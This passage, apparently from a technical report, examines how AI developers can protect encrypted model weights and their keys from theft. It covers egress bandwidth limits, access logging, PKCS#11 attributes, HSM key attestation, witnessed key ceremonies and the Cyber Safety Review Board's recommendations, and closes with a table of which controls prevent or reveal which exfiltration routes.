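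The experts RAND interviewed disagreed strongly about these limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. Some of the disagreement may come from how much text a model has to send to its users. An allowance of 50 GB a year, which is 5% of 1 TB, averages 12.7 kilobits a second, or about 400 tokens a second at four bytes each. That might be enough for one server, but a data centre that serves the public sends out far more. A developer could give each server its own allowance, but an intruder who controlled 100 servers could then move the whole terabyte in about ten weeks.

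### What developers say about their limits

AI developers have published little about their own limits on outbound traffic. The most informative statement is Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections*, from May 2025, which announced stricter safety measures for the launch of Claude Opus 4. They included "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which limit how fast data can leave the secure environments that hold model weights. Anthropic's security systems can block unusually heavy traffic if it suggests that someone is taking the weights.

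Anthropic expected the limits to become so low over time that even an attacker who had otherwise deeply compromised its systems would find it very difficult to get the weights out unnoticed, but it did not claim that they were already low enough to prevent theft. It also said that introducing the limits had forced it to work out how data leaves its systems, which had helped it detect and respond to attacks. That seems useful, since recognizing unusual traffic requires knowing what is normal. In the accompanying report, Anthropic describes its security measures as protection against non-state attackers, so they may not be enough against a foreign intelligence service.

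OpenAI has been less specific. ITPro's undated article *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use* quotes the company as relying on "access controls, infrastructure hardening, egress controls, and monitoring". In August 2026, Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* reported that OpenAI had begun stricter measures while developing Astra, a model it had not yet released. These included restricted network access, more monitoring, and stronger protection and encryption of model weights. OpenAI may have restricted network access mainly to contain the model during tests, rather than to keep thieves from copying the weights.

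None of these statements gives a rate, so outsiders can't work out whether a 1 TB file would take a day or a decade to copy out. They also don't make clear whether the limits apply to encrypted copies. Anthropic's limits refer to environments where model weights "reside", which might or might not include ordinary cloud storage that holds only encrypted files.

### Where controls on the encrypted file fail

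Encrypted copies are likely to be the least protected. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise that developers can store them under weaker security, which is reasonable while the keys are safe. Once someone copies D, an encrypted file in an ordinary storage account needs the same protection as readable weights, and should have had it from the start. The developer can restrict access immediately, but it can't create a log of who read the file earlier. RAND likewise warns that a less secure extra copy of the weights can defeat an otherwise comprehensive defence.

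Some routes bypass both the storage log and the bandwidth limit. A thief can carry a terabyte out of a building on a pocket-sized drive. An administrator can snapshot a whole disk without opening its files, so a log of file reads may have no entry for the encrypted weights. If a developer is copying the model to a new data centre, a theft at the same time would be hard to distinguish from the legitimate traffic. RAND recommends that several people, including a senior executive, approve each planned copy and fix the number of copies in advance. The developer can then at least compare how much data left with how much it meant to send.

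These controls don't help if a developer sends encrypted weights to run on a customer's own machines. The customer is supposed to have the file, and the developer can't limit traffic on the customer's network. If D leaks from any server that loads that file, the customer, or anyone who has broken into the customer's storage, can decrypt the weights without moving a terabyte of data.

A developer should therefore log every read of an encrypted weight file from the day it creates the file, and keep those logs for as long as the model is worth stealing. If D leaks and every copy of the file has been in storage with such logs, the developer can list the accounts that might have taken the file. If D leaks and any copy has been stored without them, the developer should assume that whoever has D also has the weights.

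## Showing that a key has stayed in hardware

A developer would rather show that no key ever leaked than work out afterwards what a thief could have read. Showing this is more realistic for a master key than for data keys, which go to every server that loads a model. Even for a master key, a developer can show at most that an HSM created it, that its settings never allowed export, and that every backup is where it should be.

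### Attributes that record the past

The extractable attribute in PKCS#11 shows only whether a key can be exported now. Suppose an engineer creates a master key in March with extractable on, exports it wrapped under another key, and switches extractable off in April to prevent further exports. An auditor who checks the attribute in May cannot distinguish this key from one that never left the hardware.

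Two other attributes record a key's past settings. The *Cryptographic Token Interface Standard*, an older edition of PKCS#11, defines a key as "always sensitive" if its sensitive attribute has always been on, and "never extractable" if its extractable attribute has never been on. In the example, "never extractable" would be permanently off. The rest of the key's history is in the local attribute, which shows whether the device generated the key itself.

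The *Cryptographic Token Interface Standard* forbids applications to set a key's "always sensitive" or "never extractable" attributes when they create, generate or unwrap it, so the device has to set them. In a later edition from OASIS, an application that tries to set an attribute it isn't allowed to set gets an error.

The "never extractable" attribute is much more useful to an auditor than "always sensitive". Clulow's wrap-and-decrypt attack reveals a key without changing its "sensitive" attribute, so "always sensitive" stays on. But a key that has never been extractable can't have left this way. If "never extractable" is off, someone could have exported the key, but may not have.

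Products may not follow these definitions exactly. Alibaba Cloud's table of attributes appears to list "true" as the default for both extractable and never extractable, but the same key can't be both. This may be a mistake in the documentation. An auditor can check by creating an extractable test key and reading both values.

The larger problem is that an ordinary program imitating an HSM could report any values. An auditor therefore needs a statement that only a genuine HSM could have produced.

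### How an HSM signs a statement about a key

Many HSMs can produce a key attestation, a signed statement about a key they hold. The manufacturer typically gives each device its own signing key and issues a certificate for it. Thales' *Verifying HSM Authenticity or Key Attestation* describes this arrangement for Luna HSMs and a tool for checking that a Luna HSM created a particular key. The auditor checks the signature on the statement, then follows the chain of certificates up to the manufacturer's root certificate. The auditor should get the root directly from the manufacturer, because a developer who supplied a false root could also supply a false statement.

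Outsiders can also verify where a key was generated. FMD's *Attestation*, a guide from an open-source software project, explains how users can check that a small HSM generated the project's signing keys.

Google's Cloud HSM is a useful example because its documentation covers individual fields of the attestation statement. According to a copy of Google's technical reference published by Pulumi, a maker of cloud-management software, the HSM generates and signs this statement when it creates the key. Customers can then check the key's attributes independently of Google. Google Cloud's *Verifying attestations* says that Google's and the HSM manufacturer's certificates both support the signature.

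The auditor downloads the statement and the certificates, and checks them with an open-source script from Google. Google's web console can run the script in a terminal that Google hosts, but an auditor who wants an independent check should run it on their own computer. The auditor then reads the fields:

| Field | What it records | What an auditor should find for an AES master key |
|---|---|---|
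| 0x0102 | The key's identifier | A hash of the full name of the key version that the developer uses |
| 0x0100 | The type of key | 1f, the code for AES |
| 0x0162 | Whether the key is extractable | 00, for no |
| 0x0163 | Whether the HSM created the key | 01, for yes |

(Google's guide gives the wrong field for extractability in one sentence and the right one in the next, so it is worth checking the codes against PKCS#11.)

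The auditor can infer from these fields that the key has never been extractable. The extractable attribute was off when the HSM created the key and signed the statement, and nobody can switch it on later.

When Cloud HSM has created a key, Google infers that the key has never been stored unencrypted outside an HSM. Even if that is true, there may be encrypted copies elsewhere and copies in other HSMs. Google presumably needs such copies, because without them one broken device could destroy its customers' keys.

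### What the statement leaves out

Google Cloud promises to protect an imported key only during and after the import, so the promise doesn't cover the original copy. The customer may also struggle to confirm that the HSM holds the right key. The best test is to encrypt data with the original key and decrypt it with the imported one, or the reverse. Google Cloud says this works only for asymmetric keys, because the service adds its own metadata when it encrypts with a symmetric key.

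The statement is also reliable only if the device works properly. An HSM with a fault that leaks keys would sign the same statement as a sound one. Anyone who stole a device's attestation key could forge statements, as researchers have done with TEEs. The PKI Consortium, an industry group for digital certificates, reports that Google's Cloud HSM, AWS CloudHSM and Microsoft's Managed HSM all use hardware from Marvell. A serious flaw in that hardware could affect customers of all three companies.

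A master key may outlast the certificates that support its statement. According to the PKI Consortium's *GCP CloudHSM*, trust in Google's statements depended on a Marvell root certificate that was due to expire in November 2025, and the consortium expected Marvell to replace it. An auditor should therefore keep copies of the certificates and a dated record of the check.

Even a perfect statement about the master key M doesn't cover the data key D after D is released. A developer could also have wrapped D under a second, exportable master key and still present a perfect statement for M. The auditor therefore needs a statement for every key that has ever wrapped D. To get a complete list of those keys, the auditor has to rely on the developer or on someone who watched the first encryption.

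Not every service provides these statements. The PKI Consortium's undated list shows key attestation for Google's Cloud HSM, Microsoft's Managed HSM and devices from Entrust and Thales, but not for AWS's key management service, AWS CloudHSM or Microsoft's standard Azure Key Vault. AWS's key management service can't export master keys, but without attestation an outside auditor has to rely on AWS's own claim that this is so.

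Fortanix, a key-management company, issues statements that include whether a key has ever been exportable, but only for certain types of asymmetric key. A master key for weights is usually symmetric, so these statements usually would not cover it. Microsoft's key attestation feature does cover symmetric keys, and it became generally available in June 2025, according to a Microsoft blog post (chenkaren, 2025, *General Availability*). Microsoft's *Validate Azure Key Vault Managed HSM keys with key attestation* provides a script that checks the statement against both Marvell's root and a certificate signed by Microsoft.

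### Witnessed key creation

A person in the room can see things that the HSM can't record, such as an engineer leaving with a backup card. The CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and makers of software such as browsers agree on common standards, sets rules for this kind of observation for code signing certificates in its *Latest Code Signing Baseline Requirements* (2026).

The strictest rules apply to a root key, on which all of an authority's certificates depend. The authority must write a script for generating the key and follow it. Several people must take part, in a physically secured place, and a cryptographic module must generate the key. A qualified auditor must watch the whole procedure, or the authority must film it. The auditor then gives an opinion on whether the authority followed the script and protected the key.

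It helps to have both a witness and a key attestation, because the witness can't see inside the HSM and the attestation doesn't show who received the backup cards. Investigators can also watch a film years later, when they know what to look for. But an administrator could make another backup the next day with nobody watching. The CA/Browser Forum therefore also requires certificate authorities to log every backup and recovery of their keys, and to have at least two trusted people carry them out.

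The same rules distinguish deleting a key from destroying it. In a deletion ceremony, at least two trusted staff confirm that the authority has removed a key from its HSM, but backups may remain. A destruction ceremony covers every copy, including backups. The rules allow deletion for an authority's old timestamp-signing keys. A developer retiring a master key should choose destruction, because a backup can still unwrap the old data keys.

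### The proofs that certificate authorities accept

Software publishers use code-signing certificates to show that a program comes from them. Until 2023, a publisher seeking an ordinary certificate only had to promise to protect its private key, and an uncertified USB token was enough. The CA/Browser Forum (2022) voted to require certified hardware for these keys from 1 June 2023.

A certificate authority can't visit thousands of publishers to inspect their hardware, so the rules list seven acceptable ways to prove that a key is kept in hardware. An auditor checking a developer's master key has much the same problem.

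| Proof | Who vouches for the key | What the same proof would show about a master key |
|---|---|---|
| The authority ships a device in which it has already generated the key | The authority | That the key began in hardware, if the supplier is honest |
| Key attestation | The device's manufacturer | That a genuine device created this key as non-exportable |
| The publisher uses software and hardware that the authority prescribes | The publisher | That the key is safe, if the publisher really used them |
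| An internal or external IT audit | The auditor, who may be an employee | The company's general practice more than one key's history |
| A report on the configuration of a cloud service | The cloud service | The service's settings, which may have changed |
| An auditor witnesses the key's creation | The auditor | Where the key came from, and any copies made that day |
| The publisher agrees to use a signing service that meets the rules | The publisher and the service | Little beyond what the service's own audit shows |

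Of the seven proofs on the list, only key attestation explicitly requires the device to have created the key as non-exportable. A certificate authority may accept any of them, so a certificate alone doesn't show how strong the evidence was. For a master key, a developer should supply both an attestation and a witness's report.

Customers can already submit Google's attestation statement with a certificate request, as Sectigo's *How to obtain an attestation file and CSR from Google Cloud HSM* explains. But the PKI Consortium describes matching the statement to the public key in the request as a complex process with manual steps, and its guide has only a "TODO" in place of the instructions.

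If a publisher uses a cloud service for its code-signing key, the CA/Browser Forum requires the key to be created, stored and used within the service's hardware. The publisher must also have the service log all access, operations and configuration changes on the resources that protect the key. A master key for weights could meet these conditions, but a data key couldn't, because servers use it outside the HSM. The rules cover only publicly trusted code signing, so AI developers would have to adopt something similar by choice.

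### What the Cyber Safety Review Board recommended

The Cyber Safety Review Board wrote its recommendations for cloud companies and their login systems, but several apply well to weight encryption. Because Microsoft had no logs that could show how or when Storm-0558 obtained its key, the Board wants companies to log all access to private keys and the systems that store them, and to analyse these logs continuously. It wants companies to collect evidence on their corporate networks as well as in production. Corporate networks matter because a copy of a key outside the HSM may well end up there, and the HSM's log can't show who reads that copy.

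Companies should keep the logs while a key is in active use and for at least two years after it expires. For some especially valuable logs, the Board suggests at least ten years. Under the two-year rule, Microsoft would have had to keep the records of its 2016 key from the key's creation until at least June 2025.

The certificate industry's rules are weaker on how long authorities must keep some records. Authorities must keep records of a root key's creation and backups until at least two years after they destroy the key or its last certificate ends. But they need to keep records of security events, including system crashes, for only two years after the event. If a system crashes in a key's first year, the authority could therefore delete the record in the key's third year, even if the key stays in use for another decade.

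Even the Board's two-year period may be too short for weight encryption, because a copied master key can remain useful long after the developer retires it. A developer should start the two years when the last model protected by the key is no longer worth stealing.

The Board recommends storing keys in isolated systems and, where feasible, dedicated HSMs. It concedes that traditional HSMs may not be viable in some situations and at some scales, but still considers "isolated key storage with minimal key release" appropriate. For model weights, this would mean that M never leaves the HSM and D goes only to servers about to load the model.

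The Board also asked CISA to check every year which of these practices the major cloud companies follow and to publish the results, including any refusals to answer. The published results would help developers, who otherwise depend on a cloud company's own description of how it stores keys.

### Speed and availability

The Board's concession about scale makes sense for login systems, which may have to sign a token each time someone logs in. The load can be enormous. Shekhar (2025), in *Announcing*, a post on a Microsoft blog, describes moving the Windows licensing service to Managed HSM and confidential virtual machines. The service handles billions of licensing requests and related cryptographic operations a day. Each billion a day averages

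10⁹ / 86,400 ≈ 11,600 a second.

This shows that a very large service can run with its keys protected by HSMs. It doesn't measure what an HSM can do, because Shekhar does not say how many devices share the work or how many of the operations take place inside them. Microsoft also built special high-throughput features for this service, so other customers shouldn't expect the same speed.

Loading models takes far fewer requests. If 10,000 servers each load a model once a day, the key management service gets one request every 8.6 seconds on average. If they all restart within the same minute after a power cut, it gets about 167 requests a second, roughly a seventieth of the average rate at one billion requests a day. A developer using envelope encryption therefore can't easily cite scale as a reason to keep a master key outside an HSM.

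Scale does become an obstacle if the developer also wants to keep D inside the HSM. At an illustrative speed of 100 megabytes a second, a single HSM would need about five and a half hours to decrypt two terabytes for one server, and more than six years to do the same for 10,000 servers.

Availability is a more serious problem. If the key management service fails, servers that have already loaded the model keep running, but they can't restart, and the developer can't add new ones. Engineers may respond by keeping D in memory or saving a copy for emergencies, which undermines the log. A second site reduces this temptation. The CA/Browser Forum requires certificate authorities to plan for disasters by storing critical cryptographic materials at another location, and relies on its backup rules to keep them safe. If a developer instead wraps D under separate master keys at two sites, an auditor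 needs evidence about both.

### Which controls close which routes

In the table, export, backup and import concern the master key, while dumps and debug mode concern data keys on servers. "Reveals" means that an auditor could learn that a copy exists, or that someone could have made one this way. A witness can reveal only what happens while they are present. An HSM's log can show that someone made a backup, but not whether anyone restored it on another device. "Prevents" assumes that the HSM and the TEE work as designed.

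| Control | Export | Backup | Import | Dump | Debug mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creating the master key in the HSM as unextractable | Prevents | No effect | Prevents | No effect | No effect |
| Key attestation by the HSM | Reveals | No effect | Reveals | No effect | No effect |
| Witnessed or filmed key creation | Reveals | Reveals | Reveals | No effect | No effect |
| An HSM log of all key operations | Reveals | Reveals | Reveals | No effect | No effect |
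| A second master key instead of a backup | No effect | Prevents | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Releasing keys only to server images that can't write dumps | No effect | No effect | No effect | Prevents | No effect |
| Releasing keys only to servers with debug mode off | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | Prevents |
| Storing each server's full attestation in the key-release log | No effect | No effect | No effect | Reveals | Reveals |
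| Scanning dumps for keys | No effect | No effect | No effect | Reveals | No effect |
| A key-release log with only requester, time and key | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
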